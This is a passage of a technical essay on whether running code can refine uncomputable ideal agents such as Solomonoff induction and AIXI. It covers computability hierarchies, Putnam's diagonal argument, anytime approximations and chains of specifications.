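# What it would mean for running code to refine an uncomputable ideal agent

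## Refinement, and three ideal agents that could be its target

Refinement is a relation between two descriptions of a system, one more abstract than the other. Computer scientists use it to prove programs correct. The abstract description, called the specification, defines what the system may do, and a program refines the specification if it does only what the specification allows. A developer who has proved this can reason about the program from the specification alone.

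The mathematical study of ideal agents developed separately. It deals with predictors and decision-makers that have no limit on computation: Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964; AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of that method to agents that act for reward; and, more recently, infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst case among many probability distributions. Researchers prove theorems about these agents, including some about safety, but nobody can run the agents themselves. People instead run code written with an ideal in mind. If the code refined the ideal, the theorems would apply to the code unchanged. No code does so exactly, for computability reasons explained in the next section. Anyone who wants to use the theorems therefore needs another relation between code and ideal, and needs to know which theorems still apply to the code under that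 relation.

### Specifications and exact refinement

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a percept from its environment, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history h is the finite record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function from histories to actions, and a deterministic agent program is a program that computes a policy.

A specification is a relation S between histories and actions, and S(h) is the set of actions that S allows after history h. If S(h) has one member, the specification determines the action. If it has several, the implementer may choose any of them. If it is empty, the specification requires nothing after h, and the program may do anything, including crash. Formal-methods researchers use such relations to describe many kinds of components. *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*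 (2019), a paper on controller design, describes a component by a predicate over its inputs and outputs, which may permit several outputs for one input or rule out some inputs. The paper treats the choice among permitted outputs as adversarial, so anyone relying on the component must be prepared for the worst output the predicate permits. Likewise, someone who knows only that an agent meets S must be prepared for every action in S(h).

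A program P refines S exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The program answers wherever the specification requires an answer: if S(h) is not empty, P halts on h and returns an action.
2. The answer is an allowed one: if S(h) is not empty, P(h) is a member of S(h).

*Formal Program Development with Approximations* (Boiten and Derrick, 2005) uses the same two conditions for single operations on a stored state. The conditions are deliberately asymmetric, so a program may answer after more histories than S covers and may use fewer of the permitted actions. In an example from *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988), an abstract program halves x if 2 divides x, and divides x by 3 if 3 divides x. Given 6, it may return 3 or 2. Given 7, it has no valid branch and fails. A second program halves x if x is even and otherwise divides by 3, rounding down. It always returns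 3 when given 6, and returns 2 when given 7. The second program refines the first because it settles a free choice and adds an answer where the first had none.

The same pattern holds for systems that interact with their surroundings. In *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019), which covers automata that exchange inputs and outputs, the refining system may produce only outputs that the refined system also produces, and may refuse only inputs that the refined system also refuses.

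Exact refinement is attractive because properties proved of a specification also hold for any program that refines it. Morgan and colleagues make this the definition, saying that Q refines P when Q satisfies every specification that P satisfies. For agents, suppose a theorem shows that every policy whose actions always lie in S has some property, such as never taking a certain forbidden action. If S covers every history, a program that refines S computes such a policy, so it has the property and nobody has to check the code again. The theorem must cover every policy S allows, because a theorem about only one of them does not transfer to a program that settles the free choices differently. Morgan and colleagues also note that if Q refines P, then a larger program containing Q refines the same program with P in its place. An engineer could therefore replace an ideal planning module with a refinement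 of it and keep the proofs about the whole system.

### A buffer with 256 places

The two conditions are strict, and everyday software breaks them. Boiten and Derrick give the example of a buffer, a queue in which a program stores items until it needs them. The specification of the insert operation is one line: the new contents are the old contents with the new item at the end. It sets no upper limit, which would clutter it with a number that nobody can choose well at the start of a project. The implementation has room for 256 items. It appends new items until it is full, then leaves the contents unchanged.

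Condition 1 holds because the operation always finishes, whether or not the buffer is full. Condition 2 fails at the 257th item, because the specification allows only a buffer of 257 items and the code produces one of 256. An operation that had no result when the buffer was full would never give a wrong result, but it would fail condition 1, because the specification requires a result for every state. Boiten and Derrick describe an addition operation of this second kind, which gives the correct sum below a bound n and has no result above it.

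So the 256-place buffer does not strictly meet the specification. Nor does it meet any exact refinement of the specification, since anything that refines a refinement also refines the original. The difference can be observed from outside, but by Boiten and Derrick's count, the shortest sequence of operations that exposes a buffer of size n has 2n + 2 steps. Here that is 514 steps: 257 insertions, 256 successful removals, and one more removal that finds nothing. Most users will never notice, and an engineer would call the buffer a perfectly good implementation, but the formal definition of refinement provides no way to express that judgment.

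If a specification is weakened until some program can meet it, useless programs may meet it too, as Boiten and Derrick show with another example. A garbage collector reclaims memory cells that a program can no longer reach. An ideal specification would require it to reclaim every such cell immediately, which is unrealistic. A weaker one would require it to reclaim some of them periodically, but a collector that runs once a year and reclaims nothing would meet that. Boiten and Derrick instead propose keeping the ideal and treating it as the limit of a chain of realistic specifications, an idea discussed again under approximation in the limit.

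### Solomonoff's M, and three grades of computability

The first ideal is a predictor. Fix a universal machine U, one that can imitate every other machine of its kind, and let it read a program as a string of bits and print a growing string of output. For a finite string of data x, define

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restricts the sum to minimal programs, so that a program with superfluous bits at the end does not count twice. M(x) is then the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input comes from coin flips. Short programs have high weight, so data with a short description have high M. The prediction that the next bit is 0, given x, is the ratio M(x0)/M(x).

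Suppose, for example, that only three minimal programs print something beginning with 0101. The first has 3 bits and prints 0 next. The second has 5 bits and prints 1 next. The third has 5 bits and runs forever after 0101 without printing more. Then M(0101) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 6/32, while M(01010) = 4/32 and M(01011) = 1/32. The prediction is 2/3 for a 0 and 1/6 for a 1. The remaining 1/6 belongs to the program that prints nothing more. Because the probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1, mathematicians call M a semimeasure and not a probability measure.

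M can be defined equivalently as a weighted sum of hypotheses, which is why it is also called the universal mixture. M is attractive because its predictions converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable probability distribution. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if a predictor that knew the true distribution would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E + O(√E). Different choices of the machine U can lead to different predictions on the same data, so a specification based on M has to name U. The specification is otherwise simple. The "action" is to announce a probability for the next bit, and only one value is allowed after each string.

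The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems by how far they are from being computable. Its lowest levels give three grades of how near a program can come to such a quantity.

A function is *computable* if some program, given any input and a desired accuracy, halts and outputs the function's value to at least that accuracy. The uniform distribution, which assigns probability 2^(−t) to every string of t bits, is computable because a program can count the bits and compute 2^(−t).

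A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below. M is the standard example. To approximate M(x), a program can run all programs in parallel, a few steps each, and add the weight of each minimal program that prints something beginning with x to a running total. The total only rises, and it tends to M(x). We can't tell at any stage how much is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print something beginning with x.

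A function is *limit computable* if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converges to the right value, with no promise about the path. M's predictions are of this grade. They are ratios of two rising totals, and such a ratio can move either way. In the toy case, suppose the search finds the silent program first, then the 3-bit program, then the other 5-bit one:

| Programs found so far | Total for 0101 | Total for 01010 | Predicted chance of 0 |
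|---|---|---|---|
| silent one | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |
| and the 3-bit one | 5/32 | 4/32 | 4/5 |
| and the other 5-bit one | 6/32 | 4/32 | 2/3 |

The total for 0101 climbs steadily, while the prediction jumps past its final value and comes back. As Sterkenburg explains, each later approximation of a lower semicomputable function is at least as good as the one before it, but a merely limit computable function lacks even that guarantee. For a choice among finitely many actions, limit computability means that the program changes its chosen action only finitely many times but never indicates that its current choice is final.

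### AIXI as a specification

AIXI adds actions and rewards. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of any sequence of percepts e for any sequence of actions a, written ν(e ‖ a), where a percept may not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. AIXI's hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable environments, again with allowance for a leak of probability. Its belief is their weighted sum,

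ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ w_ν · ν(e ‖ a),

with a positive weight w_ν for every environment and more weight for the simpler ones. ξ is to acting what M is to predicting.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite. A discount γ_k says how much a reward at step k counts. The discounts have a finite sum, and Γ_t is the part of that sum from step t onwards. The value of a policy after a history that leads up to step t is the expected sum of its discounted future rewards, divided by Γ_t so that it too lies between 0 and 1. Write V*(h) for the best value any policy can reach after h under ξ, and V*(ha) for the best value once the agent has taken action a. To obtain these numbers one works through a tree. At the agent's turns one takes the maximum over actions, at the environment's turns the average over percepts with ξ's probabilities, and so on without end. AIXI takes an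 action that maximises V*(ha). Its specification is therefore

S(h) = { a : V*(ha) = V*(h) }.

With finitely many actions there is always at least one maximiser, so S requires an action after every history. Sometimes several actions tie, and Leike and Hutter point out that the choice between them is arbitrary and that the definition of AIXI is therefore not unique. Because AIXI is a specification that leaves some choices open, the language of refinement suits it better than talk of "the" AIXI policy.

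Two definitions of value are in use, and they differ when an environment can stop producing percepts, as some in AIXI's class can. The version above counts every reward received before that happens. Hutter's older version, for agents with no final step, counts only the histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example where this matters. One action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a small reward and then zero reward forever. An agent using the older version picks the second action, and so fails to maximise expected reward. Anyone who claims that some code approximates AIXI should specify which version they mean.

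Exact maximisation is a great deal to ask of any agent, and the tolerant version relaxes it:

S_ε(h) = { a : V*(ha) ≥ V*(h) − ε }.

This set contains every action whose value is within ε of the best. It includes S(h) and grows with ε. At ε = 1 it allows every action, because all values lie between 0 and 1. This is the same problem as with the garbage collector that collects nothing.

Even when ε is small, a policy that refines S_ε can be far from optimal. In one example, a single known environment replaces ξ, two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 at every step, and discounting is geometric at 0.99 per step. One wrong action lowers the value by 0.01, because the agent can do everything right from the next step on. The wrong action is therefore in S_0.01 after every history. A policy that takes it every time refines S_0.01 exactly and has value 0, while the best policy has value 1. In general,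 under geometric discounting at rate γ, a policy that stays inside S_ε may fall short of the optimum by as much as ε/(1 − γ).

Always acting inside S_ε is therefore a weaker condition than being ε-optimal. Leike and Hutter call a policy ε-optimal if its own value is within ε of the best after every history. Such a policy always acts inside S_ε, since the best continuation after its chosen action is worth at least as much as its own continuation, but the example shows that a policy can always act inside S_ε without being ε-optimal. A weaker form of ε-optimality requires near-optimality only at the start. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a policy can be ε-optimal at the start and not later, because rare histories contribute little to the value at the start. If a situation has one chance in a hundred of arising, a policy that loses all the value available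 there lowers its initial value by at most 0.01. This cannot happen with exact optimality, because a policy with the best possible value at the start acts optimally after every history it can reach.

### The infra-Bayesian agent

The third ideal agent represents its beliefs with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. It chooses a policy that maximizes the lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value over the distributions in the set. If all the agent knows about a coin is that heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, a bet that pays one unit on heads has a lower expectation of 0.4 and the same bet on tails has 0.3, so the agent bets on heads. Revising a credal set after an observation is more delicate, and the later discussion of these agents covers it.

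### What is left without exact refinement

Morgan and colleagues call a specification that nothing can satisfy a miracle. The extreme case requires finishing in a state that meets an impossible condition. AIXI's S is not a miracle, because it passes their feasibility test, which requires only that a permitted outcome exist. An allowed action exists after every history, and policies that always take one exist as mathematical functions, but no program implements such a policy.

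Leike and Hutter draw the line between useful and useless ideals at limit computability, since an ideal that no ordinary machine can approximate could not guide practical work. This seems right as a minimum requirement, but the ideal's guarantee of reliability holds only in the limit, which running code never reaches. Sterkenburg objects that a predictor in use has to issue its prediction at some point, so something must decide when to stop the approximation and use the current guess. If a program makes that decision, the whole arrangement is a computable predictor and lacks the universal reliability that made the ideal worth approximating. If no program could make it, the ideal was never within practical reach.

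The engineer's 256-place buffer departs from its specification at a known point, and every proof about the unbounded buffer holds for the code before that point. Code modelled on M or AIXI may have no such point, or none that anyone could find. If no program refines S, how else could the code be related to the ideal, and which results about the ideal would then hold for the code?

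## Why no program refines these ideals exactly

No program computes M's predictions or refines AIXI's specification S. The reasons are partly different for the two ideals, and some versions of them are much higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than others.

### Where the ideals stand in the hierarchy

The hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions about a number n. A question is Σ1 if the answer is yes exactly when some number k passes a computable test. "Does program n halt?" is Σ1, with k as the number of steps the program takes. A search for k will confirm a yes, but in general no search will confirm a no. A question is Π2 if the answer is yes exactly when, for every j, some k passes a computable test. "Does program n print infinitely many bits?" is Π2, because for every j there must be a time k by which the program has printed j bits. Σ2 reverses the order (for some j, every k passes), and higher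 levels add more alternations between "some" and "every". A question is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn. The Δ1 questions are those a program can decide, and the Δ2 questions are those it can answer in the limit.

The position of a real-valued function f in the arithmetical hierarchy depends on how hard it is to decide whether f(x) is greater than a given fraction q, and that of a policy depends on how hard it is to decide whether the policy takes action a after history h. A policy is Σ1-hard if a program can translate every Σ1 question into a question about what the policy does. No program can compute such a policy, because that program could be used to solve the halting problem. A Π2-hard policy is not even limit computable.

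Leike and Hutter classified M this way in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), and AIXI in their paper on that agent. The AIXI rows below assume an infinite horizon with discounting. "Recursive" marks the value that also counts rewards received before an environment stops, and "iterative" marks Hutter's older value.

| Ideal | Level that suffices | Proved obstacle |
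|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Σ1 (lower semicomputable) | not computable |
| M's prediction of the next bit | Δ2 (limit computable) | not lower or upper semicomputable |
| ε-optimal AIXI, recursive | Δ2 | Σ1-hard* |
| optimal AIXI, recursive | Δ3 | Σ1-hard* |
| ε-optimal AIXI, iterative | Δ3 | Π2-hard* |
| optimal AIXI, iterative | Δ4 | Π2-hard* |
| ε-optimal policy, one known computable environment | Δ1 (computable) | none |
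| optimal policy, one known computable environment | Δ2 | none given |

The asterisks mark results that Leike and Hutter prove only for particular universal machines. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the iterative version has the same bounds as the recursive one.

The abstract of the AIXI paper describes AIXI as not limit computable. The proofs support this for the iterative value, at least on some machines, because Π2-hardness rules out limit computability. For the recursive value, the upper bound is Δ3 and the lower bound is only Σ1-hardness, which a limit computable policy could satisfy. Leike's 2016 thesis lists the same two bounds. These results therefore do not settle whether optimal recursive AIXI is limit computable.

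The last two rows separate the difficulty of planning from the difficulty of handling AIXI's huge class of hypotheses. When the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops, a program can find an ε-optimal policy by looking far enough ahead. With a discount of 0.99 per step, rewards more than 299 steps away make up less than 5% of the total, so a planner with ε = 0.1 can ignore them. The search would eventually finish, though it would take far too long to be practical.

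### Ties that a program cannot detect

When several actions share the highest value, S allows any of them, but a program may be unable to determine whether they tie. Suppose actions α and β are both worth 0.5, and a program has α's exact value but estimates β's as 0.5 + (−1/2)^k at stage k. The estimates converge to 0.5, but they are below it at odd stages and above it at even ones, so a program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate will switch forever. If the true values differed slightly, the switching would eventually stop, but the program can't determine at any finite stage which case holds. This is why Leike and Hutter's bound for the optimal policy is one level higher than their bound for the value function.

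Ties cause less trouble in a known computable environment, because the program can compute each action's value to any desired accuracy. With two actions, α and β, it can choose α until it establishes that β is strictly better. It changes its choice at most once, so the policy is limit computable.

Some of the difficulty comes from requiring a fixed rule for ties. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which, after the agent has observed n ones and a zero, α earns nothing, and β earns a reward if and only if n belongs to a Σ3 set A. They break ties in favour of α, so their optimal policy plays β exactly when n is in A, and computing the policy is as hard as deciding A. But S contains no rule for ties. In this environment β is never worth less than α, so a program that always plays β refines S, and their theorem does not show that refining S is equally hard.

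Accepting an ε-optimal policy removes the need to detect ties. A program can keep its current action until another action's estimated value is higher by some fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, the program switches only finitely many times. In Leike and Hutter's proof, the policy takes an action within ε of the best after every history. This keeps the policy inside S_ε but does not make it ε-optimal. Using a tolerance of ε/2^k at step k fixes this, since the losses then total at most ε and the policy is still limit computable.

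### Rewards that count only if the environment never stops

The iterative value has a further problem that remains even with a tolerance of ε. Consider an environment that runs an endless series of searches, gives a reward after each success, and produces no more percepts if a search never succeeds. Under the iterative value, entering this environment has high value if every search succeeds and zero value if any search fails, however late. Evaluating the choice to enter therefore requires knowing whether every search succeeds, which is a Π2 question. Using an environment of this kind, Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machine and some ε, every ε-optimal policy for the iterative value is Π2-hard, so no program can find such a policy even in the limit.

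Under the recursive value, rewards received before the stop still count. Looking further ahead can therefore only add reward, so a program can approach the total from below. The value is a ratio of two such quantities, so it is limit computable, as M's predictions are.

M has a similar variant, which avoids losing probability by leaving out programs that print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines the resulting mixture is not limit computable, because one would have to know which programs print forever. Solomonoff instead rescales the probabilities for the next bit so that they sum to 1, which keeps the predictions limit computable.

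### Why ε-optimal AIXI is still undecidable

For some choices of universal machine, no program can implement even the most tractable version in the table, ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value. The clearest proof is for agents with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter choose a universal machine whose mixture gives a large weight to one environment, ν. Until the agent has observed n − 1 ones followed by a zero, ν assigns the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture ξ. The agent then has one step left. Action α gives a reward of 1/2. Action β gives a reward of 1 if program n halts, but if the program runs forever, the environment stops and β gives no reward.

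The new mixture gives weight 1/2 to ν and 1/8 to ξ. If program n halts, ν contributes 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4 in favour of β. If it runs forever, ν contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in favour of α. The rest of the mixture can offset at most 1/8 of this, so the right action is ahead by at least 1/8 in both cases. For ε = 1/9, an ε-optimal policy must therefore take the right action, and a program that computed the policy from the lifetime and the history would solve the halting problem. The wrong action lies outside S_ε, so on this machine no program refines even the tolerant specification with ε = 1/9. Leike and Hutter state that a similar argument covers the recursive value with an infinite horizon.

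Other universal machines may give ν a tiny weight, and then the argument fails for any useful ε. For arbitrary machines, Leike and Hutter prove only that optimal AIXI is not computable. Their proof adapts an older argument about prediction.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In the 1950s the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for calculating how strongly evidence supports a prediction. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the attack. Putnam wanted such a method's confidence in any computable pattern to approach 1 as long as the data keep fitting the pattern. He also wanted the method to be usable, meaning that after any data one could compute how many further instances of a property would raise its confidence in the next instance above 1/2. He proved that no method of Carnap's type meets both requirements. Later writers often replace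 the second requirement with a stronger and simpler one, that the method be computable, which makes the proof short.

Take any computable predictor p, and build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, compute the probability that p assigns to a 1. If it is greater than 1/2, continue the sequence with a 0, and otherwise continue with a 1. The sequence is computable because p is, yet p never assigns the next bit a probability greater than 1/2.

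Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After k ones in t bits, it predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2). Its first prediction is 1/2, so the sequence begins with a 1. Its second is 2/3, so a 0 follows. The next four predictions are 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, so the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0. Laplace's rule never does better than a coin flip on the resulting sequence, 101010..., even though the alternating pattern is easy to continue.

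For predictors whose probabilities are arbitrary real numbers, the construction needs a small adjustment, because a program cannot always decide whether a computable number is exactly 1/2. The program can instead compute the number to within 0.01 and use that estimate to choose the next bit, which then has probability at most 0.51 under p.

M does far better on the same sequence. The sequence is computable, so some program prints it. Suppose that program is 5,000 bits long. By the definition of M, every initial stretch x of the sequence then has M(x) ≥ 2^(−5000). M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities M gave the successive bits of x. If more than about 345,000 of those probabilities were below 0.99, the product would be smaller than 2^(−5000). So at all but at most about 345,000 steps, M gives the next bit a probability of at least 0.99, while p gives it at most 0.51. A longer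 program allows more exceptions, but always finitely many. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 1, so M's probability for the next bit tends to 1.

The two predictions therefore differ by at least 0.48 at almost every step, and more accurate estimates of p bring the difference arbitrarily close to 1/2. So no computable predictor stays within a fixed error below 1/2 of M's predictions on all histories. A program that ignores the data and always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, since M's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no program has a better worst-case guarantee than this one. Better guarantees require restricting the data, and the discussion of bounded-error refinement covers them.

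The argument also shows that M's predictions are not computable, because if they were, one could build such a sequence against M itself. Sterkenburg shows that being able to approximate the predictions from below would be enough. One would extend a run of ones until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then insert a 0, and repeat. The estimate would always pass 1/2 eventually, because M assigns a high probability to another 1 after a long enough run of ones. M would then give the actual next bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often on a computable sequence, which contradicts its convergence. The construction fails for M because a program's estimates of M's predictions can go back down, so an estimate above 1/2 does not guarantee that the final value is above 1/2.

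For AIXI, Leike and Hutter replace the sequence with an environment. Suppose some computable policy were optimal under ξ. Let μ be the environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows this policy, and a reward of 1 at every step after its first departure. Since the policy is computable, μ is too, and ξ gives it a positive weight w. An agent that follows the policy in μ receives no reward, and its expected value under ξ falls towards 0, because AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. Departing from the policy would always have an expected value of at least w. The expected value of following it eventually falls below w, so the policy is not optimal. This proof works for every universal machine, and with discounting and an infinite horizon it shows that no program refines S. But w may be tiny, so the proof does not show that a program's actions must be much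 worse than AIXI's.

Putnam believed that hypothetico-deductive methods escape his argument. Such a method goes through the hypotheses that scientists have proposed so far and predicts with the first that fits the data. Its rules are simple, and it will settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg, following Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, replies that no program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so a source that supplies exactly these must itself be uncomputable. A program that took its hypotheses from people would therefore have M's universal reliability only if people could collectively produce a list that no program can.

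### A correct table that nobody can identify

With a fixed finite lifetime, a program that acts optimally always exists. Leike and Hutter point out that only finitely many policies differ over the first m steps, so a finite table can store the best one. With two actions, two percepts and m = 10, the table needs an entry for each sequence of up to nine percepts, because earlier entries fix the agent's own actions. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 entries. Exact refinement also requires an action for histories that the agent's own choices rule out, which raises the number to 349,525, still few enough to store easily on a phone.

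This is why Leike and Hutter treat the lifetime m as an input when they ask whether finite-lifetime AIXI is computable. They want a single program that produces a good policy for every m, and no such program exists on the machine with the awkward environment, even for ε = 1/9.

A single table entry shows how a program can exist without anyone being able to identify it. Suppose program n searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. In a correct table for lifetime n + 1, the entry for n − 1 ones followed by a zero is β if the search succeeds and α otherwise. Anyone can write down both candidates, one of which is right, but proving which one would require proving or refuting Goldbach's conjecture.

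No sound formal theory with proofs that a program can check, however strong, can certify an ε-optimal table for every lifetime m, with ε = 1/9. Here, "sound" means that the theory proves only true statements about such tables, and to certify a table is to prove that it is ε-optimal. If such a theory existed, a program could read m, go through all possible proofs in order of length, and output the first table for lifetime m that a proof certifies. The program would always finish, and its answer would be correct because the theory is sound. Leike and Hutter have shown that no such program exists.

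So for every such theory there are lifetimes for which it certifies no table. There must be infinitely many of them, because otherwise a program could store correct tables for the exceptions and search for proofs in all other cases. A stronger theory may certify more tables, but there will still be lifetimes for which it certifies none. The same holds for exactly optimal tables, since each of them is also ε-optimal.

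This conclusion is secure for the particular machine in the proof. It is less secure for an arbitrary machine, because Leike and Hutter address finite lifetimes in that case only in a brief parenthesis within the proof about μ. With an infinite horizon, no finite table covers every history, and the proof about μ shows that no program computes the optimal policy.

### Is incomputability a defect?

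Leike and Hutter accept an incomputable ideal as long as it is limit computable. Iterative AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable on some machines, even with a tolerance of ε. The ε-optimal recursive version is limit computable on every machine, so they consider their goal of a limit-computable perfect agent accomplished.

Solomonoff did not regard incomputability as a defect. Sterkenburg cites him and the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka for the view that, by Putnam's proof, any optimal method must be incomputable, so incomputability is no objection to M in particular. In 1997 Solomonoff proposed his theory as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Practitioners could come closer to this standard by limiting the number of computation steps and raising the limit as their machines improve.

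Sterkenburg draws the opposite conclusion from the same proof, which shows that no computable prediction method is universal. If uncomputable methods are allowed, M loses much of its appeal, because a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions is also reliable on all computable data, and its probabilities sum to 1. Sterkenburg also doubts that approximating Solomonoff induction guides practitioners. For any computable predictor, however bad, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation such that, within the limit, the machine imitates only that predictor. Every computable predictor therefore counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction.

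This last objection matters more than incomputability itself to anyone who hopes to carry theorems from an ideal over to code. Incomputability rules out exact refinement but leaves room for weaker relations. If every program satisfies such a relation, however, it cannot support a guarantee about any particular program. A developer can block the trick by fixing the universal machine before choosing the predictor. The claim that the code approximates the ideal then has definite content, though how much depends on what the developer can say about the size of the error and the time needed to reduce it.

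## Approximation in the limit

Once a developer has fixed the universal machine, they can write a program whose successive answers settle on the ideal answer if it is left running. Such programs exist for M's predictions and for ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value. But approximation in the limit is a weak substitute for exact refinement, because no program can compute how long to wait.

### An anytime algorithm for M's predictions

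Let x be the data so far. The approximating program uses the parallel search described earlier to keep one rising total for x and another for x1. Its current prediction for a 1 is the second total divided by the first. Leike and Hutter call this kind of program an anytime algorithm, since the user can stop it at any time and get a preliminary answer. They add that the answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but that we do not know how long that is.

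Suppose only two programs ever print x followed by another bit. One is 3 bits long, has weight 1/8, and prints x0 at step 10. The other is 1 bit long, has weight 1/2, and prints x1 at step 10^9.

| Steps run | Total for x | Total for x1 | Estimated chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 | none yet |
| from 10 to just under 10^9 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^9 or more | 5/8 | 1/2 | 0.8 |

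For almost a billion steps, the estimated probability of a 1 is 0, while the ideal probability is 0.8. Nothing in the earlier estimates indicates that the jump is coming. A user who stops once the estimate has stayed the same for a million steps will stop at about step 1,000,010, with the wrong answer. Extra computation can also make the answer worse. If the program outputs 1/2 until it finds something, its error is 0.3 before step 10 and 0.8 for nearly a billion steps after that.

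The program could report a range instead of a single number. The weights add up to at most 1, so at step 10 the programs that might still print x0 or x1 have a combined weight of at most 7/8. The chance of a 1 would be 0 if all of them printed x0, and 7/8 (0.875) if all of them printed x1. This range contains the true value, 0.8, but it excludes only values above 0.875.

Running the programs for longer does not reliably narrow the range. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and their weight always stays in the undecided part. M(x) averages at most 2^(−n) over the strings of n bits, so for most long strings x, a single silent program has more weight than all the programs that print x combined, and the range stays close to 0 to 1. A more sophisticated program could detect that some of the silent programs are endless loops, but no program can detect all the silent ones.

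### The missing modulus of convergence

A modulus of convergence gives, for each x and each accuracy δ, a number of steps after which the estimates stay within δ of their limit. A user who had one would know when to stop. Every convergent sequence has a modulus, but no program can compute one for M's predictions.

Suppose some program computed a modulus. A second program could then take x and δ, compute the number of steps, run the approximation for that long, and halt with a prediction accurate to within δ. M's predictions would therefore be computable, which Putnam's diagonal argument rules out. This proof does not depend on how the approximation works, so a better search method would not help.

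A modulus for one very coarse accuracy is impossible too. No computable predictor stays within 0.49 of M's predictions on all histories, so no program can compute when the estimates have come within 0.49 for good. An overestimate of the waiting time would serve just as well as the exact figure, so the waiting time has no computable upper bound either. Take any computable function of the length of x, however fast it grows. There are infinitely many strings x for which the estimates take longer than that to come within 0.49 and stay there. (If there were only finitely many, a program could store the waiting times for the exceptions in a table.)

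In *The Logic of Large Enough*, Boiten and Grundy work out rules for reasoning with the phrase "for large enough x". They show that a property may hold for each y once x is large enough, even though no x is large enough for all y at once. The property x ≥ y is an example. Similarly, the estimates come close to the ideal after each history given enough running time, but no single running time is enough for all histories, since a constant would be a computable modulus. For a finite set of histories, such as all those of up to 100 steps, the longest running time needed for any of them is enough for all of them. But no program can compute a sufficient running time for every such limit on the number of steps.

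A fixed running time also fails on long data. If a program needs at least one step for each bit it prints, then after k steps no program has printed more than k bits, and for longer data every total is 0. The developer must therefore let the running time grow with the data. M's convergence theorem first takes the running time to infinity for each history, which gives M, and only then takes the length of the data to infinity. Code has to increase both together on some computable schedule. Any such schedule gives a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence that this predictor never learns to predict.

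Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss at each step, in bits, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Its regret relative to a rival is its total loss minus the rival's. If a mixture gives a hypothesis the weight w, its regret relative to that hypothesis is at most −log₂ w on every finite sequence, because the mixture's probability for the data is at least w times the hypothesis's own. So M's regret relative to a program of 5,000 bits never exceeds 5,000 bits. On the sequence built against a computable schedule, however, the approximation gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2 and so loses at least one bit per step, while a program that prints the sequence loses nothing. After a million steps the approximation's regret is at least a million bits, and it keeps growing. Every computable approximation of M therefore has unbounded regret relative to some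 program, which M never does.

### Chains of specifications

Boiten and Derrick designed a development method around a similar problem in ordinary software, the buffer with 256 places. They replace an idealised specification with a chain of realistic ones, S1, S2, S3 and so on, and treat the chain as equivalent to its limit. A chain without a limit has no meaning in their method. For the buffer, the nth element Buf_n has room for n items, and the limit is the unbounded buffer.

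Development then consists of four kinds of step. The developer can

- introduce a sequence, by replacing a specification with a chain that has it as its limit;
- refine each element of the chain in the same way;
- replace the sequence with another whose limit is the same, or refines the old limit;
- compromise, by picking one element and discarding the rest.

Boiten and Derrick apply all four steps to the buffer. The developer replaces the unbounded buffer with the chain Buf_n, then replaces that chain with the chain of even-sized buffers Buf_2n, which has the same limit. The developer then implements each even-sized buffer as two copies of Buf_n in series, and finally sets n to 256.

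Introducing or replacing a sequence is correct by definition, since a chain counts as equivalent to its limit. The compromise generally does not preserve correctness. Boiten and Derrick want developers to postpone it as long as possible and record where it happened, so that everything before it can be reused with a different n. They prefer this to retrenchment (see bounded-error refinement), which allows inexact steps throughout development.

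Neilson (1990), in *From Z to C*, had already proposed a relation of this kind, called ∞-refinement. In Boiten and Derrick's account, B ∞-refines A if B contains constants for resource limits, A does not, and B refines A in the limit as those constants go to infinity. Later steps may give the constants particular values. Boiten and Derrick object that the constants enter as unspecified numbers, which a later refinement may restrict in any way that leaves the specification satisfiable. A reader of the development then can't easily tell an ordinary refinement from a step that fixes a resource limit at, for example, 256. Their own method fixes limits in a separate step, whose name makes clear that something is lost.

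### Convergence depends on the metric

Whether a chain has a limit depends on how one measures the distance between two specifications. Boiten and Derrick's first measure, the program-length metric, uses the shortest sequence of operations that exposes a difference. If that sequence has length n, counting initialisation as one operation, the distance is 2^(−n), so two specifications are closer when it takes more operations to tell them apart.

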